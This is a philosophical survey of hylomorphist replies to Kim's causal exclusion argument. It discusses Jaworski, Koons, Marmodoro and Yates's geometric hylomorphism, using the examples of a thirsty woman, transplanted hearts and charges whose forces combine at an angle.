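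Jaworski also addresses the supposed completeness of physics. In replies to comments on his blog, he argues that physicists discover the basic materials of the world by setting aside how things structure them. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that there is no structure, just as it would be to conclude that a house has no plan because a catalogue of building materials does not mention one. This is a reasonable warning against inferring too much from the success of physics. But it does not quite answer Robinson's argument, because physicists don't set aside the positions of particles or the forces between them, and Jaworski grants that these are sufficient for what the woman's body does.

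His reply to the charge of mere explanation therefore seems to work only for someone who already thinks that a cause is whatever we correctly cite in answer to a "why" question about an event. If that is so, and some of these answers are irreducible, then thirst is a cause and Kim's argument fails. But Kim meant something more demanding by "cause", since he asked what brings the movement of her arm into existence. On this understanding, Jaworski has shown that her thirst explains her action, but not that it helps produce the movement. Norris (2019), in *Hylomorphism and the mind-body relation*, compares Jaworski's theory with its physicalist rivals and reaches the similarly conditional verdict that it deserves to be taken as seriously as they do, but that its merits ultimately depend on whether Jaworski can dispel doubts about the reality of structure.

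Jaworski could remove those doubts by making structure one of the factors that determine how the physical world develops. As Yates says, structure could not then be called causally idle. But the lower-level conditions would no longer be sufficient by themselves for what the woman does, and Jaworski would have to give up closure, which he has tried throughout to keep. Robinson thinks that a hylomorphist who wants form to have real effects must give it up, and Koons is willing to do so.

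## Wholes that determine the powers of their parts

A hylomorphist can reject closure without saying that the woman's thirst pushes her neurons around. In *Staunch vs. Faint-Hearted Hylomorphism* (2014), Koons proposes that the parts of a substance, such as her neurons, have at least some of their powers because of the whole. If he is right, the smallest constituents of her arm and their laws do not by themselves fully determine how it moves, because what the constituents can do depends partly on her. Microphysical closure would then be false, and Robinson's argument would not apply, since it targets hylomorphists who accept closure.

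### What a whole could add to its parts

Koons begins with a dilemma. If all the powers of a whole come from the powers and relative positions of its parts, then the whole has no basic powers, and calling its arrangement a form is no advance on materialism. If the whole has basic powers of its own, then it is something more than its parts, and it is no longer obvious that they compose it. It might be a separate thing that interacts with them, as Descartes thought the soul interacts with the body.

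His solution is to make the whole and its parts depend on each other. The whole would then not be a separate thing, because it depends on its parts, but it would still have a causal role, because they depend on it. This is difficult to explain without contradiction, and he thinks two other hylomorphists, Michael Rea and Anna Marmodoro, have not managed it.

As Koons reports, Rea identifies the nature of a thing with a power that unites the powers of its parts. In a molecule of sodium and chlorine, for example, the powers of the two atoms operate together to produce a power of the molecule, and any other power the molecule gets from this cooperation depends on that one. But Rea also says that natures are fundamental powers, and a power that arises from the cooperation of the parts does not seem fundamental. The definition also allows a thing to have more than one nature. A woman's digestive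 organs cooperate, as do the organs that circulate her blood, and each kind of cooperation could produce its own uniting power.

Koons prefers to say that some powers pass from the parts to the whole. When someone stands on a scale, we can ask whether she moves the pointer or her particles do. If both do, one of them seems redundant. But if the powers associated with weight have passed to her, she alone moves the pointer.

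Marmodoro takes form to be what re-identifies the parts. When elements compose a substance, they lose their distinctness, and what each one is then depends on what the whole is. Koons sets out the quick reply to Kim that this gives her. The parts can hardly make the whole redundant if they could not exist without it.

However, it is unclear whether form, on Marmodoro's view, is something in nature. Simpson, in *Hylomorphism*, explains her view using an electron. Physicists find a mass, a spin and a charge bound together, and think of them as belonging to a single thing. According to Marmodoro, the unity of that thing comes from our thinking of it in this way. Simpson allows that Marmodoro avoids the usual version of Kim's problem, because she denies that a substance has any actual parts that could compete with it. But Marmodoro thinks that the basic powers exist whether or not anyone groups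 them into substances. Kim could therefore ask whether those powers are sufficient for the movement of the woman's arm. If they are, our thinking of her as one thing adds no further cause of the movement.

### The transplanted heart

Marmodoro's reply to Kim relies on the thesis that a part of a substance cannot exist outside a whole of the right sort. Koons distinguishes two versions of this thesis. On the strict version, a part can exist only in the particular whole it belongs to, so a woman's heart could exist only as hers. On the looser version, it can exist only in some whole of the same kind. Koons finds the looser version more reasonable because it allows a human heart to survive being transplanted from one human being to another.

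But the heart usually spends some hours in a box, when it is not part of anyone's working body. Koons suggests in a footnote that it remains a part of the donor until the recipient's body has integrated it, because until then it is still supposed to be helping the donor's body to function. This is hard to accept if the donor is dead, as heart donors usually are, because the heart would then be part of a living thing that no longer exists. The looser version also has trouble with transplants between species. It seems to imply that if surgeons put a pig's heart into a human being, the pig's heart ceases to exist, even if it goes on beating.

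Koons (2022), in *Essential Thermochemical and Biological Powers*, holds that an organ can exist only as a part of its own organism or as a *remnant* of it, something left over when the organism has lost the organ or died. This accounts for the heart in the box, which is a remnant of the donor, but it makes the end of the operation more puzzling. Either the heart in the recipient's chest is still a remnant of the donor, in which case something that is not a part of her pumps her blood, or a new heart replaced it at some point, in which case nobody received the donor's heart.

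These puzzles raise a question about causation as well as about what we should count as the same heart. A heart outside the body can keep beating for some time if it has a supply of oxygen, so its power to contract does not seem to depend from moment to moment on any whole organism. But it has lost the power to circulate someone's blood. A hylomorphist will say that it lost this power by ceasing to be a working part of a body. A physicalist will say that it lost this power because it is not connected to any blood vessels, which explains the loss using only other parts and where they are.

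The thesis is even less plausible for particles than for hearts. If it applied to them, whenever the thirsty woman drank a glass of water, the particles in the water would cease to exist and new ones would take their place in her body. In 2014, Koons rejected this consequence because he accepts Aristotle's principle that something must persist through every change. He therefore restricted the thesis to organs, cells and other relatively large parts, and held that elementary particles remain the same individuals when they enter or leave the body.

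### Down at each moment, up through time

Koons says that the body gives its particles some of their powers. It does not give them their existence if they can exist outside it. On his view, every elementary particle has *primary* powers, which it never loses and which enable it to join with others in making up a larger substance. It also has *secondary* powers, which depend on its circumstances and, surprisingly, include charge and mass. An electron in a living body has a different set of secondary powers from an electron on its own, and this set comes at least partly from the living thing. The two sets may be so alike that nobody could tell them apart by looking at the electron.

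He then states two conditions on a composite substance:

- *Sustenance*: the whole exists at a given moment because its parts have been cooperating, over a period leading up to that moment, in the process that keeps it in existence.
- *Instrumentation*: for every causal power of the whole, some part has a power that derives at least partly from it, and the part's using that power would serve a natural end of the whole.

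Koons describes the dependence between a whole and its parts as a zig-zag. The whole depends on its parts at each moment (*sustenance*), and the parts depend on the whole as time passes (*instrumentation*).

*Another Motivation for First Matter*, a critique of his theory, illustrates this with the heart. At noon, a woman has the power to circulate her blood. Because she has this power, her heart has the power to pump, and because her heart has that power, cells in its natural pacemaker have the power to produce the electrical impulses that make it beat. The dependence continues down to the elementary particles, and none of it takes any time.

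The upward part of the zig-zag does take time. Because her heart, lungs, and the rest of her body were working just before noon, she is still alive at noon and has the power to circulate her blood. The beating of her heart at noon then helps to keep her alive a moment later, when her heart will again get its power to pump from her.

The theory treats her reach in the same way. Her neurons and muscles have the power to contribute to reaching because she has the power to reach for the glass. Koons says that a whole acts on one of its parts only by means of another part, so she never acts on her neurons from outside. Kim can still say that, given the neurons' powers, the events in them are sufficient for her arm to move. But the neurons have those powers because of her, so the sufficiency of these events does not show that she contributes nothing.

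Like nonreductive physicalists, Koons thinks that the higher-level and lower-level causes are connected too closely to compete, but he reverses the direction of dependence. Nonreductive physicalists say that the higher-level cause gets whatever powers it has from the lower-level one, so Kim can reply that only the lower-level cause produces the effect. He cannot say this to Koons, because on Koons's view, if either cause gets its power from the other, the neurons get theirs from the woman.

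### Whether the zig-zag is a circle

Kim objected to theories on which wholes and parts determine each other. *Another Motivation for First Matter* explains that he considered a whole with a property that emerges from the powers of its parts and, at the same moment, causes one of the parts to have one of those powers. He thought this was incoherent. If a woman's power to circulate her blood at noon came from her heart's power to pump at noon, and her heart's power came from her power to circulate her blood, neither power could come first.

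The zig-zag avoids this simple circle because it leads back to an earlier time. Her heart's power to pump at noon depends on her power at noon, which depends on what her heart did before noon.

Koons's formal statement of *sustenance* needs one correction, because it has the process that keeps the whole in existence continue up to and including the moment in question. If the beating of the heart at noon is part of what makes the woman exist at noon, and the heart beats at noon with a power it gets from her, the account is circular again. Koons can avoid this by counting only what the parts did earlier, as he does when he describes the zig-zag informally.

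Koons has more trouble with an objection from Brian Cutter. Organisms have quite general powers, such as the power to build a nest. The powers of their particles are highly specific, since a bird's particles have to move in a particular way for it to build a particular nest. Cutter asks how a general power could give rise to such specific ones. Koons replies that an individual bird has specific powers too, which the nature of its species and the primary powers of its particles jointly produce. These specific powers then give rise to the secondary powers of the particles.

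On this account, dependence at a single moment runs up from the particles' primary powers to the bird and then down from the bird to the particles' secondary powers, instead of only downwards. This is not circular, because the primary and secondary powers are different. But a materialist can ask what the bird adds. The answer has to be the nature of its species, and Koons has to show that this is more than the tendency of suitable particles to cooperate. That is difficult given his 2014 view that a thing's form is a process in which its parts cooperate.

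Simpson thinks the process that keeps an organism alive is more than a series of events among its parts, because it has a goal. When billiard balls collide on a table, the whole process is just one collision after another. Building a house is different, because we cannot explain why the stages happen in that order without mentioning the house the builders are trying to produce. Simpson thinks the organism's process is like building a house, except that its goal comes from the organism's own form. But this makes the reply to Kim depend on there being goals in nature that nobody intends, and someone who doubts that a form can move anything is likely to have the same doubt about these goals.

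### Form as what transforms the parts

*Another Motivation for First Matter* argues that Koons, in trying to avoid dualism, has gone back to materialism. He holds that a particle keeps its nature and primary powers when it enters a body, and that only its secondary powers change. This change is not essential to the particle, just as starting a new job is not an essential change in a person. But staunch hylomorphists are supposed to think that acquiring a form changes what the components are. If the particles in the woman's body are what they always were, she is an organised collection of tiny substances and not a substance herself.

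The paper's remedy is Aquinas's doctrine of first matter, also called prime matter. First matter has no nature of its own and is purely a potential to be something. If it is the most basic matter in Socrates, even an electron in his body gets its nature from his form and is essentially a part of him.

The criticism is fair to Koons's 2014 theory, but he has since adopted a version of prime matter himself. He now says that the water in his veins is not the same individual water that he drank, although no chemical test could distinguish them. He considers this an unavoidable drawback of his theory, but one worth accepting. He had earlier refused to accept a similar claim about particles. The difference, as Simpson explains, is that bits of prime matter persist when the woman drinks, and these can belong to different substances at different times.

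Simpson argues that hylomorphists have to accept a transformation of this kind if they want wholes to have irreducible powers that make a difference to what happens. On Jaworski's view, matter has the same powers inside an organism as outside, and these are enough to determine where it goes, which leaves nothing for the organism to determine. Rearranging the matter would not help, because only things that already have properties can be arranged. If form transforms matter, the parts have no definite powers when considered apart from the whole, so they are never enough to determine where anything ends up. Kim's argument then fails, because it assumes that the state of the parts is enough to produce everything else.

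Transformation would solve the problem, but it may not be the only solution. The emergentist Timothy O'Connor thinks that a composite thing can gain the power to act directly on its own particles while they keep all the powers they had. For example, an organism might deflect a few electrons in the synapses of its brain, and ordinary physical processes would then make its arm move. Koons objects that this gets the powers of animals wrong, because an animal's basic powers are to move its head and limbs. He seems right about animals, but his objection does not show that O'Connor's view is impossible. Another alternative is Pinheiro da Silva's view that structure constrains which physical possibility comes about. Neither O'Connor nor Pinheiro da Silva has to say that the water changes when the woman drinks it.

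### The cost of denying closure

Physiologists have found no special forces in living bodies, and Koons does not expect them to. He accepts on empirical grounds that particles in the body have powers close to those of similar particles elsewhere. His theory is therefore consistent with the physiological evidence that Papineau cites for closure.

The drawbacks of Koons's view are mostly theoretical. We would ordinarily say that two electrons repel each other by the same power wherever they are. Koons has to say that they do so by one power in a test tube and by a numerically different one in a woman's arm. He also has to say that every electron's nature provides for every kind of substance it could join and every role it could have there. On his view, an electron that has never been near a living thing already has in its nature whatever it needs to be part of an oak root or a pigeon's eye.

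Cutter objected here too, asking why we should think a particle's powers depend on the whole if the particle would have exactly similar powers without the whole. Koons answers with the analogy that he could speak even if he lived alone in a state of nature, but as a member of a political community he can also speak on a jury or at a town meeting, so his power of speech has gained a new dimension. In the same way, electrons in a body can do things they could not do outside one.

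The analogy doesn't quite show what it needs to. When a juror says "guilty", her words have consequences they would not have if she were alone, because other people will act on them. But her tongue and lips move just as they would if she were alone. Similarly, an electron in the woman's arm may contribute to a reach, which no isolated electron can do. Kim would agree, but would still say that the electron and its neighbours do all the moving.

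This leaves Koons with an awkward choice about whether particles in living bodies always behave as physics would lead us to expect. If they sometimes behave differently, which he allows, the whole would have an obvious effect, but nobody has observed them doing so. If they always behave as expected, the whole explains why they have their powers, but not why anything moves one way instead of another. Koons rejects a rival theory, on which parts acquire a purpose from the whole and keep all their native powers. He calls it a sophisticated form of epiphenomenalism because he thinks the purposes would make no physical difference. He says his own theory does better, since powers derived from the whole at least have physical effects. But if those effects are just what they would have been without the whole, a critic could reasonably describe his theory the same way.

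### Whether quantum physics helps

Simpson thinks quantum physics gives us an independent reason to doubt microphysical closure. Quantum theory often describes a particle as being in a combination of several possible states, but a device that measures the particle shows one definite result. Physicists disagree about how this happens. Some theories keep the same microscopic laws everywhere and add something to the usual account. In one, particles very occasionally settle into a definite state at random, and in another, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. Simpson finds these additions contrived. He prefers a 2018 proposal by the physicist Barbara Drossel and the cosmologist George Ellis, in which the result depends on the particle's surroundings. A measuring device is a large object with a temperature, and its heat affects the particle in a way that leads to a definite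 result. If this is correct, what a particle does depends on its macroscopic context as well as its microscopic state. Simpson says the proposal makes the same predictions as its rivals, so the case for it rests on its being simpler or more natural.

Even if Drossel and Ellis are right, their theory gives no special role to minds. Koons, who makes a similar argument, imagines an ice cube in a box with a mechanism that will either melt it or leave it frozen, depending on a quantum event. He thinks the cube can't be in a combination of the two states, because the form of the whole cube, not the quantum state of its particles, determines whether it is solid. He adds that no conscious observer is needed, which is welcome if one wants to avoid idealism, but it means that even an ice cube can fill this gap in microphysics.

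Even if the argument threatens a closure principle that requires microscopic causes, it may not threaten Kim's, which requires only a sufficient physical cause. The temperature of a measuring device is a physical property, so a particle and its warm surroundings could together be that cause. Likewise, if the behaviour of an ion in one of the woman's neurons depends on the temperature of the surrounding tissue, Kim can include that temperature in the physical cause and ask again what her thirst contributes.

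To get any further, a hylomorphist has to claim that organisms affect their parts as measuring devices affect particles, and that they do so partly through their mental states. Ellis thinks that higher levels shape lower ones throughout nature, including where chemistry meets biology, but he is extrapolating from a disputed theory of measurement. Koons goes further, saying that perception and thought partly determine the powers of bodily parts. He says the soul can guide the breaking of microscopic symmetries without exerting any new force or violating conservation laws. A symmetry breaks when the laws favour none of several outcomes and one of them happens, as when a pencil balanced on its point falls to the left.

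But to reach, the woman needs many events in her nerves and muscles to occur in a coordinated way, and this must happen more often when she is thirsty. If physical circumstances already fix the chances of all these events, and her thirst does not change them, then her thirst does not make her more likely to reach. If her thirst does change the chances, then even the indeterministic version of closure is false, and physicists should in principle be able to find that the outcomes in her brain differ from their predictions. The difference would appear in how often events happen, even if no new forces were involved.

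Showing that the woman as a whole has a causal role also doesn't show that her thirst has one. The zig-zag applies to her heart as well as to her neurons, and her heart would beat even if she never thought or felt anything. Someone could therefore accept that the living woman gives her neurons their powers and still hold that her thirst is a by-product of what they do. Koons would probably reply that an animal's power to move its limbs is a power to move them as guided by sensation, so thirst belongs to the exercise of that power. This view of animal movement is plausible, but it needs a separate argument because neither *sustenance* nor *instrumentation* implies it.

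He says his theory explains why brain damage impairs the mind, because a substance does everything through its material parts. Yet he also leaves room for Aristotle's view that purely intellectual activity needs no bodily organ. If the woman can think without using any part of her brain, she is to that extent separate from her parts, which is the second horn of the dilemma he began with.

A hylomorphist who finds all this too hard to accept might still want to say that what a heart can do depends on the body it belongs to. Yates thinks they can say so without denying closure.

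## Structure as a condition on powers that physics supplies

David Yates agrees with Koons that the form of a living body partly determines what its organs can do. But Yates is a physicalist, and he thinks a form can do this even if basic physics supplies every causal power. He sets out his view, which he calls *geometric hylomorphism*, in a 2026 chapter, *Hylomorphism, or Something Near Enough*. He identifies a thing's form with its geometric structure, the pattern its parts make in relation to one another. The parts and the distances between them ground this pattern, so the form of the thirsty woman's body is not an extra ingredient of the world. Yates claims that her body's form still makes a causal difference that nothing else makes.

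### Four closure principles

Yates distinguishes four closure principles, each stronger than the one before. The last comes from his earlier paper, *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation* (2024).

1. *Causal closure*: Kim's premise, which requires a sufficient physical cause for every physical effect.
2. *Strong closure*: in addition, the physical properties of that cause give it all the powers needed to produce the effect.
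3. *Very strong closure*: the *basic* physical properties of the cause give it all those powers.
4. *Super-strong closure*: in addition, giving things powers is the only causal work that properties do.

Causal closure rules out physical events that have only nonphysical causes, but it allows a nonphysical cause to contribute a power of its own alongside a physical one. Suppose that the state of the woman's brain guaranteed, at the same moment, a nonphysical feeling of thirst, and that only the brain state and the feeling together had the power to move her arm. The brain state would still be sufficient for the movement, because it guarantees the feeling. Causal closure would therefore be true, but strong closure, which rules out such nonphysical contributions, would be false.

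A physical property is basic if a thing does not have it in virtue of having other properties. Yates's examples include electric charge, mass-energy, spin and the distances between particles. The shape of a molecule is not basic, because the distances between its atoms ground it. Very strong closure therefore implies that shapes supply no powers of their own. In *Demystifying emergence*, Yates (2016) argued that the shape of a water molecule does supply new powers, but he has since changed his mind.

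According to Yates, basic physical properties such as electric charge can give a woman the power to reach for a glass. Her reach consists of many small events among particles, and these properties supply the power to produce each of them. Once all of these events have happened, nothing else has to happen for her to have reached. He thinks the evidence against special forces supports this principle.

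Kim probably has super-strong closure in mind when he says that closure leaves mental properties with no causal work to do. If basic properties supply every power, and supplying powers is all the causal work there is, then we could in principle fully explain the woman's reach in terms of basic properties. Yates accepts very strong closure but rejects super-strong closure, because he thinks that when several powers operate together, something has to determine how they combine, and that determining this is also causal work.

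Yates answers Kim by distinguishing two senses of "physical". In *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2018), he calls a property *broadly* physical if it is either basic or suitably dependent on basic properties. A mental property could then be distinct from every basic physical property, as the distinctness premise requires, and still belong to the sufficient physical cause that closure requires, rather than compete with it as a second cause. This works only if some broadly physical properties contribute causally in ways that basic ones don't, which Yates has to show.

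### Conditional powers

Yates explains this work using the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's notion of a *conditional power*, which a thing has if it would have a certain power given some further property. Being knife-shaped gives an object the conditional power to cut wood if it is made of steel, and the conditional power to cut butter if it is made of wood. A steel knife has the power to cut wood outright, or *simpliciter*. Its shape alone does not give it this power, and neither does the steel, since a steel ball cannot cut wood.

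Shoemaker's conditions are further properties of the knife itself, but Yates thinks conditions can also lie outside the object. For example, the woman's heart has the power simpliciter to pump blood around her body. If surgeons took it out, the muscle would be unchanged, but it would have this power only on condition that someone reconnected it.

Yates stresses that being connected to a body is a condition for the heart to have the power to pump, not simply a trigger. If something interrupts the electrical signal that makes the heart beat, the heart stops, but he thinks it still has the power to pump. (He says the signal comes from the brain and not from the heart's pacemaker, but this doesn't affect the point.) Taking the heart out of the body removes the power itself.

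Yates acknowledges that this distinction is controversial. He did not use it in his 2024 paper, where he said that charged particles already have their powers and that geometric structure is one of the conditions for exercising them. That is enough to reply to Kim but not to support hylomorphism, because if a heart on the operating table has merely stopped exercising its powers, the form of the body never determined what the heart could do.

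He also explains why he no longer thinks that structure itself supplies powers. Electric charge gives anything that has it some powers simpliciter, such as the power to repel things with the same charge. There is no comparable power that everything of a certain shape has. A water molecule and a plastic model of one have the same geometric structure, but they behave differently in an electric field.

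### The same charges at a different angle

Yates's main example involves the electric field that two charged particles produce at a nearby point. Each particle contributes a field with a strength and a direction, which physicists represent as an arrow drawn from the point. They complete the parallelogram with the two arrows as sides and take its diagonal from that point as the total field, or *resultant*.

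Suppose the charges are equal and positive, and each is 1 unit away from the point. Each contributes a field of 1 unit, directed straight away from itself. If the angle between the two contributions is θ, the strength of the resultant R is:

R = √(1² + 1² + 2 × 1 × 1 × cos θ) = √(2 + 2 cos θ)

At 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5, so R is √3, or about 1.73. If one charge moves around the point, staying 1 unit away, until the angle is 120 degrees, cos θ becomes −0.5 and R falls to 1. A charged particle placed at the point would then accelerate about 58% as much as before, although the charges, their distances from the point and the strength of each contribution are unchanged.

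The angle exerts no force and the charges supply all the power, so the example is consistent with very strong closure. But the angle determines how much the two contributions reinforce each other. If Yates is right, Robinson's argument from closure relies on a false premise, that a structure can be efficacious only by exerting forces of its own.

Forces may combine in this way because of the particular force laws we have, or because of the nature of space and time, for instance because space has no preferred direction. Yates prefers the second explanation, on which forces would still have combined in the same way if the laws had been different. He does not mean that space exerts forces on things. He thinks his argument needs only the fact that forces do combine like this.

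### Whether the angle is a further cause

There is an obvious objection. When the charge moved, its distance from the other charge changed too, and distances are basic. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the two charges from the point, and d is the distance between them, the law of cosines gives:

cos θ = (r₁² + r₂² − d²) / (2r₁r₂)

So the three distances fix the angle. Since r₁ and r₂ are both 1 here, the earlier formula becomes R = √(4 − d²), which contains no angle. R is 1.73 when the charges are 1 unit apart, and 1 when they are 1.73 units apart. We can even specify which way a particle released at the point would go by how quickly its distance from each charge would begin to grow. The angle therefore looks like another description of the same three distances.

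Yates replies that there is nothing special about the distance between the charges. Adding a third arrangement to the two above makes his point clearer:

| Distance of each charge from the point | Distance between the charges | Angle | Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60° | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 120° | 1 |
| 1.73 | 1.73 | 60° | 0.58 |

The distance between the charges is the same in the second and third arrangements, but the resultant forces differ. That distance makes a definite difference to the resultant force only given the other two distances. Yates thinks this is because the three distances fix a geometric structure only together.

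Yates says the same about water. In a water molecule, each hydrogen atom is one bond length from the oxygen atom and 1.58 bond lengths from the other hydrogen atom, so the two bonds meet at about 104.5 degrees. Each bond is slightly negative at the oxygen end, and because the molecule is bent, the effects of the two bonds do not cancel out. This gives the molecule a positive side and a negative side, which is why it lines up in an electric field. Yates concedes that we can deduce all this from the distances, but he thinks we have to deduce the molecule's shape first, and that the distances matter because they give the molecule that shape.

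Yates is right that no single distance produces the effect on its own, but it doesn't follow that anything beyond the three distances together contributes to it. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and oxygen is present, yet we don't conclude that the combination of these three causes is a fourth cause. Yates could say that the formula containing only distances includes the angle implicitly, since the fraction in the law of cosines is the cosine of the angle. But a critic could equally use that identity to say that the cosine just stands for a combination of the distances.

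Yates has a better reason for distinguishing the angle from the distances. The angle can stay the same when the distances change, as it does in the first and third arrangements, where it is 60 degrees. But this makes the angle a more general property that several sets of distances can ground, much as being scarlet and being crimson can each ground being red. Yates himself complained that Jaworski's structure does no more causal work than redness, but he thinks geometry is different. If we explain something by a property defined by its causal role, we could always cite whatever fills the role instead and lose only some generality. He thinks we could not fully explain the resultant without geometry, but the calculation from distances suggests that we could.

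The example also depends on counting distances as basic but angles as higher-level. One of Yates's referees objected that what a water molecule and a model of it share is their "relative spatial relations". Yates replied that the phrase must refer to the directions of the parts from one another, and so is just another name for geometric structure. But it is unclear why directions should be less basic than distances. Even a single charge has a field with a direction, so physicists need directions before there is anything to combine. If directions are basic, the angle between them adds little to what basic physics already includes. If only distances are basic, the angle is a higher-level property, but the distances seem to be enough without it.

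Yates has shown that the arrangement of things makes a causal difference, but physicalists already believe this, as Seager pointed out in the case of the squashed man. Robinson believes it too, since his full description of a salt crystal includes the position of every ion.

Yates credits Alastair Wilson with another objection, that the charges may explain why the particle accelerates while the geometry explains only why the charges explain it. In that case basic physics would still drive everything that happens. Yates admits that he does not know how to refute this, but he says that we need geometry to predict the acceleration, and that it would be very odd if we did not also need it to explain the acceleration. This is not very persuasive, because we also need arithmetic to make the prediction. Yates could give a stronger reply. The rule for combining forces is the same in every case, so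 it might well belong in an explanation of why other explanations work. But the angle is a fact about one particular arrangement, and someone can change it by moving a charge. It resembles the charges in this respect, so it seems to belong among the causes of the acceleration even if it is nothing more than the distances.

### How a body and its parts can ground each other

Yates counts an arrangement as a form only if it is stable over time and plays an irreducible role in how the parts interact. Two charges that happen to be near a point do not make up a substance. He counts water molecules, human bodies and some machines, including computers, as substances, but thinks a statue probably is not one. He does not try to say exactly when parts make up a whole.

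Yates then tries to make sense of Aristotle's claim that a severed hand is a hand in name only. If a thing's conditional powers make it what it is, a heart is still a heart outside the body, because it keeps the same conditional powers. If its powers simpliciter make it what it is, it stops being a heart when surgeons remove it, although nothing inside it changes. Yates tentatively prefers the second view, because he thinks that being a heart means filling a certain role, and that a thing can hardly fill a role with powers it would have only in other circumstances.

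It follows that the parts and the whole depend on each other. The organs make up the body, but the structure of the body is part of what makes them organs. This sounds circular, but Yates describes an order in which it could happen:

1. Some pieces of matter come to be arranged in a certain way. They need not be hearts or hands yet.
2. The arrangement turns some of their conditional powers into powers simpliciter.
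3. Because they now have these powers, they are a heart, a hand and so on, and they can keep the body going.

The third step leaves the arrangement as it was, so the structure that made the parts into organs is still there afterwards.

Koons avoids a circle by spreading the dependence over time, but Yates allows it to run both ways at a single moment. He therefore has to deny the standard assumption that grounding runs only one way. He also has to deny that grounding is always transitive. On his view the heart grounds the body and the body grounds the heart, so if grounding were always transitive, the heart would ground itself. He argues that making up a whole and giving a part its identity are such different relations that we shouldn't expect transitivity to hold across them.

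Yates may be giving up more than he needs to. The fact that certain pieces of tissue have a certain arrangement grounds the body. The arrangement grounds the fact that one of those pieces is a heart. These are different facts, so if grounding is a relation between facts, there is no circle. But this also shows how modest his claim is. For Yates, a piece of muscle becomes a heart in something like the way a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, though his death need not change anything inside her. He would accept the comparison, since he says that the change involves nothing mysterious. Koons would want more, because he thinks an electron that enters a living body acquires a different set of powers.

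### Glasses and sleeping hands

Yates acknowledges that this creates difficulties. When he takes off his glasses, he can read his own text only on condition that he puts them back on, so he has lost a power simpliciter. Yet he has surely not become a different person, and he says he has no theory that explains why not. Presumably only some of a thing's powers make it what it is, but he has no criterion for telling which. Koons and Marmodoro can at least say that the form determines which, because on their views form is irreducible. Yates can say only that some powers are more important than others to an individual conceived in a certain way. He imagines a being whose whole purpose is to read, and suggests that it would be less artificial to count its glasses as part of its form.

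Temporary paralysis raises a similar problem. An anaesthetised hand cannot grasp, and if it has lost the power to grasp, it seems to have stopped being a hand. Yates would then have to say that the patient has a new hand when the anaesthetic wears off, because that is what he says about a hand that surgeons cut off and sew back on. By the same reasoning, we would lose our hands whenever we fell asleep and our eyes whenever we closed them.

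He answers that an anaesthetic only *masks* the hand's powers. A fragile vase packed in a padded box is still fragile, although it will not break while it is in there. In the same way, a numb hand still has the power to grasp but cannot exercise it. Permanent nerve damage, by contrast, changes the structure of the body, so a hand paralysed by it does stop being a hand.

Yates admits that this reply depends on a principled distinction between removing a power and preventing its exercise. The distinction is hard to draw when a nerve to the hand is severed and surgeons repair it the next morning. During the night, the cut stops signals to the hand just as an anaesthetic would. But the cut changes the body's structure and the anaesthetic does not, so Yates seems committed to saying that the patient lost the hand overnight in the first case and kept it in the second.

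These problems need not undermine his reply to Kim, because they concern what makes something a hand. One could drop that part of the theory and still hold that the arrangement of things determines how their powers combine.

### From shape to thirst

Yates also has to connect structure with the mind, because the woman's thirst is not the geometry of her body, even if that geometry makes a difference to how her arm moves. In 2024 he conceded that his account of vectors might not extend naturally beyond chemistry, but saw no reason in principle why higher-level properties should not play a similar role in neuroscience and psychology.

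His most detailed attempt, in the 2018 paper, concerns patterns in time instead of space. Groups of neurons often fire rhythmically. According to a hypothesis Yates takes from the neuroscientist Pascal Fries, groups communicate best when their rhythms are coordinated. Suppose one group represents an apple, another represents a pear, and both send signals to a third group, which alternates between being receptive and unreceptive. If the apple signals arrive while the third group is receptive and the pear signals arrive while it is not, only the apple signals get through. Which signals get through depends on the *phase angle*, which measures how far one rhythm lags behind another. Yates compares it to the angle between the two bonds in a water molecule.

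The comparison has some mathematical basis. Two steady oscillations of the same frequency, each with a height of 1, add up to an oscillation of height 1.73 if they are 60 degrees out of phase, and of height 1 if they are 120 degrees out of phase, just like the two electric fields. But in Fries's hypothesis, signals get through or fail to get through depending on the state of the cells they reach, rather than simply adding up. Yates later called his comparison "a vast oversimplification", though he still thinks it has some merit. The objection about distances also applies here. If we already know when each signal arrives and how receptive each cell is at that moment, it is unclear what mentioning synchrony would add.

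Yates proposes that synchrony is part of what conscious experience *is*. His evidence includes an experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, who showed people a red grating in one eye and a blue grating in the other, each flickering at its own rate. People see the two gratings alternately in this situation, and they pressed switches to report which one they saw. Magnetic sensors recorded more synchronised activity at a grating's flicker rate when people reported seeing it, even between distant parts of the brain.

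This is only a correlation, and long-range synchrony can also increase under general anaesthesia. Yates replies that synchrony alone is not enough, because it has to connect the neurons that represent something perceived with those responsible for higher cognition. He calls his proposal a sketch that is probably too simple to be correct.

If something like it is true, it might help with the sensation of thirst. Feeling thirsty could partly consist in a rhythm that lets signals about the body's need for water reach the systems that plan action. But if synchrony is only how the brain makes information widely available, and consciousness is the availability itself, then the new effects are due to synchrony, and Kim could still ask what being conscious contributes.

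Beliefs and desires are harder to account for, because what they cause depends on what they are about. The woman reaches for the glass rather than a pear because she wants water. Yet Yates allows, for the sake of argument, that what a mental state is about gets all its causal powers from the neural states that realise it, and he claims a new causal role only for synchrony. Synchrony could explain why a signal reaches its target, but the same synchrony could have carried a signal about a pear. So even if his account of consciousness is correct, it leaves Kim's problem about beliefs and desires largely unsolved.

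In a footnote, Yates mentions a possible extension of the theory but does not develop it. Robert Cummins holds that a mental state represents whatever has the same structure as it does. If he is right, the structure that makes a state about something might also give the state some of its effects. The idea is easiest to apply to something like a mental map, since a pattern of neural activity could share the layout of the table the glass is standing on. It is much harder to say what structure the woman's brain could share with the water she wants, or what would make the state a desire for water and not just a representation of it.

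## Refusing the division between mental and physical causes

Kim counts the woman's thirst and the state of her brain as two separate causes of her reach, and then asks what is left for the thirst to cause. Some Aristotelians reject this division. One way to do so is to deny that the thirst and its bodily side are two things. Another is to say that the woman herself, strictly speaking, moves her arm, rather than her thirst or her brain state. One could accept either claim without the other, and they face different difficulties.

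### Anger as a single state

In *The Undivided Self*, a 2021 study of Aristotle, David Charles aims to dissolve the mind-body problem instead of solving it. He thinks the problem rests on an assumption that dualists and physicalists both inherited from Descartes, that mental and physical features have separate definitions. As Reece explains in a review of the book, a purely psychological feature can be defined without referring to anything physical, and a purely physical feature without referring to anything psychological. If anger consisted of a purely psychological desire for revenge and a purely physical boiling of the blood, we would have to explain why the two go together, and which of them makes the angry man strike.

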